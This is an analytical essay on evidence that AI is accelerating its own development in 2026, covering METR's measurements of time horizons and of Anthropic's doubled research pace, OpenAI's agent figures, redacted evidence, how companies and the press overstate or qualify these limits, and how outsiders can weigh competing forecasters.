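| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

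This is a rough calculation from two points per month, and the bottom row extrapolates to tasks much shorter than those it starts from. But the result is close to Naam's 16 minutes. In the same data, the task length at 50% is over two hours and has been doubling about every five months, while at 80% it has hardly changed.

The likely reason is that agents perform so unevenly. If they fail at a quarter of all requests, however short, they can't reach 80% success at any length. An 80% horizon of a few minutes therefore means that researchers can't hand an agent a random task and expect it to finish, though agents may still be useful for longer work.

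Some requests are also vague or impossible, unlike METR's tasks. A busy researcher may type one line and leave the agent to guess the rest. Naam raised OpenAI's success rate to allow for such requests and for faulty tools. The size of that adjustment is a judgement, but he says it doesn't change his overall conclusions. OpenAI's September figures also left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and an AI estimated how long each task would take a person.

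Differences between kinds of work can be larger than Naam's gap. METR (2026) found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. It adds that benchmark builders mostly choose tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within a year or two. Scores on such tasks are likely to rise quickly, even if other parts of a researcher's job change slowly.

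The claim that the gap is growing has its own weakness, because researchers change what they delegate. Suppose agents improve from 60% to 80% on routine tasks and from 10% to 30% on difficult ones. If four-fifths of requests are routine at first, the average success rate is 50%. If researchers then trust the agents with more difficult work, until half the requests are difficult, the average rises to only 55%, even though the agents improved by 20 points on both kinds of task. The average can also overstate improvement if researchers learn which requests to avoid. OpenAI warns that such changes may have affected its figures, and Google has published data for only one period, which can't show a trend.

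OpenAI could largely settle this by saving a few hundred requests from one month, along with the files as they were then, and giving the same requests to each new model. The tasks would still be as messy as real work, and changes in the success rate would no longer depend on which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

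## How much AI already speeds up its own development

OpenAI's figures measure how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them, but not how much sooner the next model arrives as a result. People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, so the simplest way to estimate this speedup, asking researchers, is unreliable.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed. They submitted tasks from software projects they already worked on, and METR chose at random which tasks they could do with AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and experts predicted a cut of 38–39%. But the tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics educator 3Blue1Brown. Even afterwards, the programmers believed AI had made them faster.

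The 19% slowdown is now out of date because the tools have improved so much. Even at the time, one participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that a slowdown was believable with the AI of a few months earlier, but much harder to believe with newer models. The participant had also kept some tasks out of the trial because they seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. Other tasks were left out because they were large and open-ended, which made them hard to describe, though AI might have saved more time on them.

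METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and mentions the new data in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). This time the selection of tasks made the result unreliable, because programmers chose which tasks to submit partly by how well AI suited them. Suppose AI halves the time for tasks that make up half of a programmer's work and makes no difference to the rest. If the programmer submits only the tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will find no benefit, although AI has cut the total working time by a quarter. People become less willing to work without AI as it gets more useful, so this kind of trial becomes harder to run as its result becomes more important.

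Surveys avoid that problem but again rely on unreliable self-reports. METR asked technical workers separately about speed and value, and also asked how much money they would want in return for giving up their AI tools. Such questions make it harder to count trivial extra work as a gain, but the answers are still opinions.

### Faster staff and faster models

Anthropic has relied on staff surveys to judge how much its models help with research. When METR reviewed the company's February 2026 risk report, it recommended surveying more people, reframing the questions and offering more finely graded answers. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative, which can matter in a small survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) takes into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. It no longer objects to how the evidence is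 presented, but still recommends a better survey.

In March, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Mythos Preview increased their output. The median answer was fourfold, though the company thought this was somewhat too high, The Decoder reports. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from about the same time, puts the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at a factor of about 1.6, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. That estimate excludes Mythos Preview, so the better model may explain part of the difference.

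Researchers can also estimate individual gains from records of finished work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from the eightfold rise in code per engineer that Anthropic had reported. In a simple economic model where coding and other work contribute equally, an eightfold rise in code would mean about 2.8 times (the square root of eight) as much research. Kwa tried several standard models, and all implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output.

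The calculation assumes that each line of code is as good as before and that AI doesn't use more lines to do the same job. Anthropic said that Claude's code was still somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. Kwa also notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

Estimates of these individual speed-ups have risen much more than estimates of the company's overall speed-up.

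| Period in 2026 | Individual speed-up reported by staff | Estimated speed-up of the company's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | About 4 | "Well short of" 2 |
| Summer | About 6 | Less than 2 |
| October | About 12 | About 1.9, including causes other than AI |

The first two figures in the right-hand column are Anthropic's and the last is METR's. The summer figure for individuals comes from The Indian Express, which reports that staff using the newest internal model claimed twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The three staff figures come from different polls about different models, so they don't form a proper trend.

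### What METR found inside Anthropic

To measure the overall speed-up, METR had to look at the models rather than ask staff about their own work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and examined test scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and compute, staff numbers, and spending on AI agents. It took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse the data.

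METR would have been surprised by a clear acceleration, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends partly on adding compute. The company's other inputs would probably have to grow very fast to speed up overall progress.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR fitted one rate of improvement on the index to models from before October 2025 and another to later models. The newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

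That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. When METR tried others, such as leaving out certain models or using different benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Rodriguez explains in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that almost every version still came out at around twice the old pace. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 is a judgement that also accounts for the unpublished evidence.

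METR's finding depends heavily on the three unreleased models. Zvi notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos had brought a single jump and the underlying pace hadn't changed. Anthropic had estimated a lower speed-up, of at least 1.5 in its report on Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's report, and 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5. According to Infobae, METR's figure was higher because it included the newest internal models.

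METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not why AI progress has sped up. Steady growth in compute can explain steady progress, but not a faster pace.

The case that AI caused the acceleration rests partly on timing, since progress sped up around the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. Researchers also told METR that they could now try many ideas at once and see which ones worked. Rodriguez cites Anthropic figures in which Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish early in 2026 but about a quarter by August, under human supervision. These findings are consistent with METR's view that AI is now the main cause, but progress could also have sped up because the company improved its methods for other reasons in the same months.

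METR gave little weight to the staff's claim of a twelvefold gain, partly because people had put little effort into answering the polls. It found the interviews and surveys consistent with a doubling of the overall pace, but they are also consistent with a wide range of other figures.

METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic provided more information.

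### What 80% of the acceleration means

METR's guess that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration doesn't mean that AI is responsible for 80% of Anthropic's progress.

If the old pace is 1, the new pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, and something else accounts for the other 0.18. Adding AI's 0.72 to the old pace gives the speed-up of about 1.7 that the AI Futures Project's forecasters used. AI's contribution is about 38% of the progress Anthropic now makes in a year (0.72 out of 1.9).

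One can also treat the causes as multiplying each other, as when better tools and better data each make the other more useful. AI's contribution is then 1.9 to the power of 0.8, which is also about 1.7. The uncertainty in the measured pace affects the result much more than the choice of method does. The table below uses the additive method and keeps AI's share of the increase at 80%.

| Measured pace, compared with the old pace | Pace with only AI's part of the increase | AI's part of all current progress |
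|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 1.3 | 23% |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 27% |
| 1.9 | 1.7 | 38% |
| 2.8 | 2.4 | 51% |

The 80% is also a guess. If AI caused only half of the increase, a measured pace of 1.9 would imply a speed-up of 1.45. On the other hand, Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, so the speed-up compared with having no AI at all could be somewhat larger.

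### Other explanations for the faster pace

Rising spending could explain some of the acceleration, since Garicano and Imas found that each unit of AI progress costs more than the last. Even if training compute isn't the cause, a company can spend more on staff, data, experiments and running agents. If a company doubles its pace by quadrupling its research budget, the acceleration is real, but each improvement costs twice as much, and the company may not be able to quadruple its budget again.

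According to Rodriguez, METR replies that a burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. Spending on agents is harder to separate from the effect of AI, since companies can get more help from AI by paying for more agents. So high spending doesn't show that METR was wrong about the cause, but it is a better reason to doubt that the pace will keep increasing.

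The philosopher Toby Ord objects instead that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez considers this the strongest objection. If the index rose by 19 points in a year but five of them came from the jump, the underlying rate was 14 points a year. Compared with an old rate of ten, that is a speed-up of 1.4 times instead of 1.9. Ord's estimate is also 1.4.

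Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the test scores were not the main evidence for METR's conclusion, only the evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. But Shlegeris's reply doesn't help outsiders check whether Ord is right about the scores. The newest internal models are better public evidence against Ord, because the index should have returned to its old rate of growth after a single jump.

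Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when compared with the rest of the industry. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate was again 1.4, but for a different reason. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, which is easier than finding new methods because it could learn from their work. Or its earlier scores might have understated its progress, perhaps because it had trained its models less specifically for the benchmarks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested this with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's estimate, but ended up convinced by it.

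An unusually slow start would also make the estimate too high. If Anthropic's index had been rising by 10 points a year but 12 would have been normal for a company in its position, a current rate of 19 would be only about 1.6 times normal. METR lists a slow baseline among the main reasons its estimate could be too high, along with causes other than AI and the index's focus on tasks that are easy to check.

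METR also gives reasons why the estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seem to have increased again recently, and AI may soon automate more of the research. The index has also sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where scores haven't started rising much faster even though AI is solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

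Most of these objections alone would lower the figure of 1.9, but not to 1. Several could be right at once, and their effects would add up. If a one-off jump raised the measured pace from 1.4 to 1.9 and the baseline was also a sixth too low, the remaining speed-up would be about 1.2, and AI may not account for all of that. However, some objections may overlap, because catching up with rivals and a slow baseline could be two descriptions of the same thing.

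### Evidence that outsiders can't check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could still publish its conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had removed material and which conclusions depended on it.

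Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Besides the commercial reasons, he argued that helping other companies go faster would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but thought the decision was right.

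The argument about risk is plausible. If a particular way of using agents had doubled a company's pace, its rivals would want to know about it. But the argument applies less to some of the other missing information. For instance, an estimate of how soon compute might become a bottleneck need not reveal how to get around it. Readers can't tell how much of the redacted material was of that kind.

METR admits that the public has to trust its judgement far more than it should on a question this important. Much of the evidence has several plausible readings, and even the researchers at METR and Anthropic who have seen it are very unsure how it fits together. So publishing everything might not end the disagreement, but it would let people who doubt METR's conclusion show exactly where they think it went wrong. Zvi suggests that the US Congress should ask to see the full report.

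Outsiders can also look for signs of the acceleration in the price of compute, as Todd did in May. Better algorithms make each chip more useful, so the price should rise if algorithms are improving quickly compared with the supply of chips. Todd thought prices might be rising. But they would also rise if customers wanted to use more AI, so this test can't show whether AI is speeding up research.

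### Why OpenAI's acceleration looks smaller

OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily, but the company's models show much less acceleration. They improve by 16.4 ECI points a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 for leading models.

The two companies' figures use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, when the company may have been improving unusually slowly. The baseline for OpenAI is the leading models from every company, at a time when reasoning models had already sped up progress. METR's figure of 1.4, which includes other developers, is more comparable to OpenAI's, although the companies' indexes still use different tests.

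The average also covers the last months of 2025, when agents can't have contributed much, because OpenAI's median researcher still hardly used them at the beginning of 2026. Suppose the company's models improved by 14 points a year from August to December and at a faster rate for the next ten months. To average 16.4 over the whole period, the later rate would have to be 17.6, about 1.26 times the earlier one. Agents could therefore have had a larger effect than the average suggests, but on these assumptions they would not have come close to doubling the rate of improvement.

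Token use is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose only 1.6-fold. Research might have sped up by less than 1.6 times, since researchers presumably ran the most promising experiments first and the additional ones were less valuable.

None of this rules out a doubling at Anthropic, which may use its agents more effectively, but it makes one company's result weak evidence about the whole industry. METR has not made a comparable study of OpenAI, and a fair comparison would require running the same tests on both companies' unreleased models.

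### Anthropic's own judgement

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI development, and the company has changed its view of whether it has reached that threshold. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure was above two.

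METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. With uncertainty this large, the difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's broader criticism that the public report understated the acceleration.

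On 10 November, five days after METR published its study, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market launch that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with earlier versions. In October, Anthropic had warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In early November, it added that this had already happened.

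The announcement doesn't quite confirm METR's estimate, because Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, as the policy allows. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The policy also requires that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration, so the decision implies that Anthropic doesn't expect the current speed-up to be a one-off.

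Companies have good reason to act on expectations, because test scores show a faster pace only after the research behind it is finished. A company that waits for a clear trend will make its safety decisions late. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

McCandlish promised on 5 November that within weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing. A week later, Zinner found no separate announcement about the threshold in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was still the August risk report.

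## How companies, forecasters and the press present these limits

Most people learn about AI self-improvement from company blog posts, news reports and viral essays, and few read stock-market filings or research appendices. Limits on compute, data and testing often appear in these posts, reports and essays, but far from the claim that readers will remember.

### Eight documents from 2026

In February, OpenAI wrote that its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was "instrumental in creating itself". It then described a more limited role, in which its staff used early versions to debug the model's training, manage its release and analyse test results. Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, repeated the phrase that month in *Something Big Is Happening* (2026), an essay with 80 million views, according to Wikipedia. Fortune ran a shorter version, *Something big is happening in AI*. The newsletter Faster,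 Please! replied in *AI anxiety* that economies absorb new technology slowly.

The Indian Express carried a New York Times article on METR's time-horizon chart. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* in June, and MIT Technology Review published a sceptical article, *AI’s recursive self-improvement might not come so quickly after all*, in August. OpenAI announced its "automated research intern" in September. On 2 November, Anthropic added a warning about faster AI progress to the filing for its stock-market launch, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026).

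| Document | Main claim | Compute, data and testing | Where the qualification stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-5.3-Codex | The model helped create itself | None in the claim itself | The explanation after it |
| Shumer, in Fortune | AI does his technical work, and other office jobs are next | No limits on AI research, only on how fast employers adopt AI | Body |
| *AI anxiety* | The economy will change gradually | Energy and equipment, as limits on the economy | Headline and body |
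| The Indian Express | AI is speeding up, with "no obvious limit in sight" | The tests cover only programming and AI research | Body |
| Anthropic, June | AI is speeding up its own development | Chips and energy could slow progress; data gets a brief mention; some tests are too easy | Opening, body and footnotes |
| MIT Technology Review | Self-improvement may take longer than the industry promises | AI already generates training data and improves chip use | Headline |
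| OpenAI, September | The company has its research intern | Compute may become a tighter limit; data isn't discussed as one; measurements are preliminary | Opening, body and appendix |
| Anthropic's filing | AI may soon speed up progress dramatically | Safety testing may not keep up | The same passage, among the risk warnings |

Training data gets the least attention of these limits. One exception is the Transformer article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. Chips may be easier to write about because their sales and prices are public, while companies keep their training data secret.

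### Effort that readers take for results

Anthropic put the eightfold rise in code per engineer in its introduction, but warned only much later in the text that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. Fortune (2026) repeated the figure near the top of its report without the warning beside it.

OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday is also easy to misread. It measures how long agents run, in units of eight hours, so an agent that runs for eight hours and achieves nothing still adds a full workday. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) opens by saying that the agents produce "more than three days of research output" for every day people work, and quotes OpenAI's more careful wording further down. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* correctly explains that the figure shows how much work OpenAI gives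 to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

OpenAI warned in an appendix that measures such as the amount of code are "hard to interpret". It also pointed out that its researchers had much more compute than in 2025, which could partly explain why they ran more experiments.

Some of OpenAI's other evidence is closer to a result. Researchers now ask for technical help less often in one of the main internal channels, and OpenAI knows of no other channel where people now answer those questions. Agents therefore seem to have removed a source of delay, though this doesn't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

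### Trend lines drawn past the data

In June, Anthropic wrote that if METR's trend held, AI might manage tasks that take people days by the end of 2026, and tasks that take weeks in 2027. The 2026 prediction has come true, as METR has since measured time horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days. Extending a trend can therefore be reasonable if readers know what it measures and what would have to stay the same for it to continue.

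Anthropic described these as tasks that AI can "reliably complete", but explained in a footnote that the measure requires success only half the time. The New York Times reporter also used "reliably" when explaining the chart. Most people would take the word to mean a higher success rate than that.

Shumer left out the "if" and told readers they can be almost certain that if AI can "even kind of" do something today, it will do it "near perfectly" in six months. Results from OpenAI's research agents provide a partial test of that prediction. Between March and October, the agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks but still failed at more than half of them.

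The reporter, not METR, wrote the phrase "no obvious limit in sight." Beth Barnes, who runs METR, had told him she wasn't sure how long the trend would continue. METR's tasks could reliably measure only up to 16 hours, so the chart couldn't have shown a limit beyond that.

### Limits that nobody has seen yet

Anthropic considered that progress might stall, and listed research judgement, chips and energy as possible causes. It said it included this scenario "for completeness" and thought it unlikely, mainly because every ability it could measure had followed the same curve and it had "not yet seen that curve bend."

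A curve can look almost straight on a logarithmic chart until it is close to its limit. Suppose an ability follows a standard S-curve, in which the percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the maximum already reached. At 10% of the maximum, the ability still grows at 90% of its original rate. Ordinary noise in test results could easily hide that slowdown, yet only a little over three more doublings are possible. A curve that still looks straight is some evidence that the limit isn't immediate, but little evidence about the next few years.

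METR's statement about bottlenecks at Anthropic can be misread in the same way. Shortening it to "METR found no bottlenecks" leaves out its 12-month limit and METR's doubts.

### A milestone that the company defined for itself

Whether OpenAI has met its goal of building a research intern depends heavily on how the goal is worded. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" in a post that Jang quotes. In March, Heaven (2026) described it in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* as an "autonomous" intern able to do tasks that would take a person a few days. When OpenAI announced that it had met the goal, it defined the intern as a system for "well-defined research tasks under human direction".

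Heaven, rather than OpenAI, may have chosen the word "autonomous", so this doesn't prove that OpenAI made the goal easier. The larger problem is that OpenAI named no success rate. Agents would fit the definition whether they completed one in ten or nine in ten of the tasks that take a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded the result.

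OpenAI made some of this easy to criticise by naming a date almost a year in advance, prefacing its claim with "According to our measurements", and disclosing how often people had to step in. Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, includes none of this, although the article's first paragraph gives the definition.

### Claims that grow in the retelling

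A company's cautious statement can become a confident one when the press first reports it. Anthropic wrote in June that recursive self-improvement was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions were ready for. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) kept the "could" in its headline, but its first sentence said that AI "soon" would "be able to advance itself without human involvement".

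Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option of a pause, and that the company expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Fortune reported that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause. In May, Anthropic had promised to publish more about how AI tools were speeding up its work. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described this as a promise to tell the public "when the machine starts building itself".

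A change of terms can have the same effect. In the November filing, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. 凤凰网 reported in its headline that recursive self-improvement was close at hand, and defined this as a stage at which AI's abilities grow explosively. But the threshold is only a doubling of the pace, which a company can reach while people still direct the research.

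The article included Anthropic's qualifications that the estimate concerned future models, that no current model had crossed the threshold, and that the company planned to keep people involved in development. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, so its warning was well founded, but the headline was still inaccurate.

OpenAI added to the confusion in September by using the abbreviation RSI without spelling it out (Willison, 2026). Willison called the term "their new AGI", referring to artificial general intelligence, another goal that companies define in different ways.

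A claim can also become stronger within one document. In the main text of its June essay, Anthropic wrote that many of its staff believed Claude's code was now about as good as code written by people, but that not all of them agreed. The essay repeated the claim in large type without mentioning the disagreement.

One of the essay's charts compares Claude's suggestions for the next step in research with people's choices. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work when a researcher had gone off course, and showed Claude only what had happened up to then. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged the newest model's suggestion better 64% of the time. Anthropic warned in the main text that this wasn't a fair comparison, because it had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly.

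The most useful comparison is in a footnote. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. In an equal mix of the two kinds of moment, Claude would win roughly 42% of the time. The chart doesn't show how Claude would do in ordinary research, because that depends on how often researchers go off course.

### How sceptics do the same

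Sceptics often cite old results as if they described current AI. The best-known example is METR's 2025 trial, in which AI slowed programmers down by 19%. According to The Indian Express, sceptics used it as proof that AI coding was mostly hype. The trial's date matters when citing it today, because METR's later, less reliable estimate was a speed-up of about 20%.

Some writers present current limits as permanent. Pickering (2026) promises in the subtitle of *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* to explain "Why AI Can't Build Itself". Part of his argument is that people still set the goals and check the training data. That is a good reason to distinguish today's AI assistance from full automation, but it doesn't show that people will always have to do these jobs.

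Others draw a general conclusion from very little evidence. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* accurately describes the study by Kirgis and colleagues, in which experts rejected both papers that agents had written. But its headline generalizes from those two papers to AI agents as a whole.

Two of the critics' replies also fail to address whether AI is speeding up its own development. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, grant that AI completes complex tasks at record speed and object mainly to Shumer's frightening tone. *AI anxiety* openly sets technological advances aside and discusses leisure, regulation and the cost of reorganising businesses. These are good reasons to expect AI to affect the economy more slowly.

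Rajat Kumar answered Shumer more directly in *Something Big Is Being Sold*, which checks Shumer's essay claim by claim. Kumar found almost no lies, but accused Shumer of presenting facts without their caveats. The same criticism applies to anyone who quotes the 19% slowdown without its date.

Sceptics can put their concessions in headlines and subtitles, where readers will see them. Lambert writes in the subtitle of *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement "is real" but doesn't lead to a fast takeoff. MIT Technology Review's headline includes "might not" and "so quickly", which leaves room for self-improvement to happen later.

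### What the publishers stand to gain

Companies that raise money on the promise of self-improvement have a reason to make it sound close. On 1 June, three days before it published *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft of its stock-market filing. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the later public version as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, with a warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals without it.

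The investment firm GV helped lead a $650 million investment in a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence. In a piece also titled *Recursive Superintelligence*, GV summed up the case as "AI is code, and now AI can code." The slogan leaves out the experiments, data and tests a company needs to find out whether the new code makes a better model.

Financial motives don't explain everything these companies publish, since investors don't usually want to hear that a company might support a pause. Some critics see even the warnings as marketing. Scientific American describes the suspicion that Anthropic wants to attract regulation to leading AI companies while it continues to race, and quotes the computer scientist Mark Riedl on the "hype train". But if both boasts and warnings count as marketing, we can't use the motive to judge which statements are true.

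Investors can sue over misleading statements in a stock-market filing, and over serious risks that a company leaves out. Lawyers therefore tend to include risks that may never happen, but they have good reason to remove an invented figure. Shumer faced no comparable check on his essay. He disclosed that he builds and invests in AI products, and invited readers to share the essay and follow him for advice on the best models.

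People who worry about AI also have a reason to stress how fast it is moving, because urgency helps them win support for safety measures. METR gets most of its money from private philanthropies and shares a building with many AI safety groups, but it also published the trial that sceptics like to quote. When the New York Times reporter asked METR's researchers how likely an intelligence explosion was to begin in 2026, their answers ranged from under 1% to about 10%.

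Opponents of regulation have interests too. Chilson and Frazier have positions at the Abundance Institute, and their reply to Shumer recommends tax credits for AI training, more school choice and laws that protect a "right to compute". They complain that fear leads legislators to restrict AI. Their criticism of his tone may still be right, but they had reason to publish it whether or not his technical claims were correct.

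OpenAI's position is mixed. On the day it announced its research intern, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. But Kahn notes that Pachocki also called the need to build defences the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly.

Commercial secrecy makes these motives harder to judge. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes Anthropic's redactions to METR's report and then immediately mentions that the company hoped for a $1.4 trillion valuation. He also writes that Anthropic commissioned the report, which could suggest that it paid METR, but METR took no payment. A company would have reason to hide a highly effective method from rivals and an approaching bottleneck from investors, so the redactions are not evidence of either.

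## Judging forecasters and experts from outside the field

Knowing who gains from a forecast doesn't show whether the forecast is right, and most readers can't redo the research behind it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably trust one expert more than another without becoming an expert too. The philosopher lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well they answer the other side
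- how many other experts agree with them
- what other experts think of them, including their qualifications
- their interests and biases
- their record of being right

Each of these helps a little in the dispute about self-improvement, but each can also mislead.

### An outsider checks the mathematics

Laypeople can't judge most of the technical statements in an expert's argument, but they can notice when one expert answers every objection and a rival doesn't. Goldman considers this a sign of greater expertise, though not proof. Quick, smooth answers are a less reliable sign, because people can practise them.

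Both sides of this dispute answer their critics at length, so readers outside the field learn more from the parts of an argument they can check themselves. In June 2025, a pseudonymous physicist called titotal checked the model behind *AI 2027*. One version of the model assumed that each doubling of AI's time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, any number of doublings fits into 45 months, so the starting time horizon hardly affects the forecast.

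Suppose AI needs 12 more doublings to automate coding, each doubling takes less time than the last, and all 12 take about 32 months. If today's AI were a thousand times worse, it would need 22 doublings instead of 12, but automated coding would arrive only about eight months later. With a constant doubling time, it would arrive 45 months later.

titotal argued that the forecasters had given little justification for this curve, that it fitted past data badly, and that a graph they had shared didn't match their own model. Eli Lifland replied for the forecasters. He accepted some of the mistakes and offered titotal $500 for finding them, but maintained that automated coding by 2027 was still a serious possibility.

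AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that 80% time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical *AI 2027* trajectory from the model, but only 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

The critique showed that the predicted date depended heavily on an assumption, not that the date was wrong. METR's doubling times have since shortened, as the forecasters expected, but this doesn't justify the 10% figure in particular.

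### Agreement within one circle

Goldman shows that when a majority of experts hold a view, the extra supporters may add no evidence for it. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, someone who has heard the guru's opinion learns nothing more from hearing the followers repeat it.

The same holds for less devoted followers. Suppose expert X believes a claim and expert Y agrees. Y's agreement should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

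chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false

If Y is just as likely to agree with X either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's pace of improvement has doubled, and that METR would report a doubling 80% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't. METR's report of a doubling then raises the reader's estimate to 80%. If ten commentators accept the report, but would have accepted it whether or not it was true, the estimate stays at 80%. If a researcher then confirms the doubling with separate data, and was twice as likely to do so if it had happened than if it hadn't, the estimate rises to 89%.

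Much of the agreement in November 2026 came from commentators. Within five days of METR's report, Cotra had published alarming conclusions from it, and so had Lifland and colleagues. They usefully worked out what a doubling would mean but added little evidence that it had happened. They also belong to the same circle. Cotra works at METR, although she didn't work on the report and saw only the public version. She thanks Greenblatt, Lifland and Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo for comments or discussion.

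Tadepalli's check should count for more because he used public data and expected to find METR wrong. OpenAI's figures are also separate evidence, and they show a much smaller acceleration.

Agreement among many insiders can also be hard to interpret. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement listed in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. It calls for an international effort to develop ways of managing the speed of AI development. The signatories know the work well, but many share employers and internal data, and someone can support such an effort without expecting an intelligence explosion soon. Agreement among sceptics is also hard to interpret when many of them rely on a single study, as they did with METR's 2025 trial of programmers.

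### Praise, qualifications and interests

Asking experts about each other works best when the person asked has no stake in the answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, saying a reader could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the next four years. But Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, also helped write *AI 2027*. Praise from an opponent, such as Naam, is more convincing. He calls the forecasters' charts misleading, but he also describes the forecasters as honest and competent and says many of their predictions have been "stunningly accurate".

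Other experts are much harsher. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). A layperson deciding whether to trust Marcus or Naam on this has to evaluate them in the same way.

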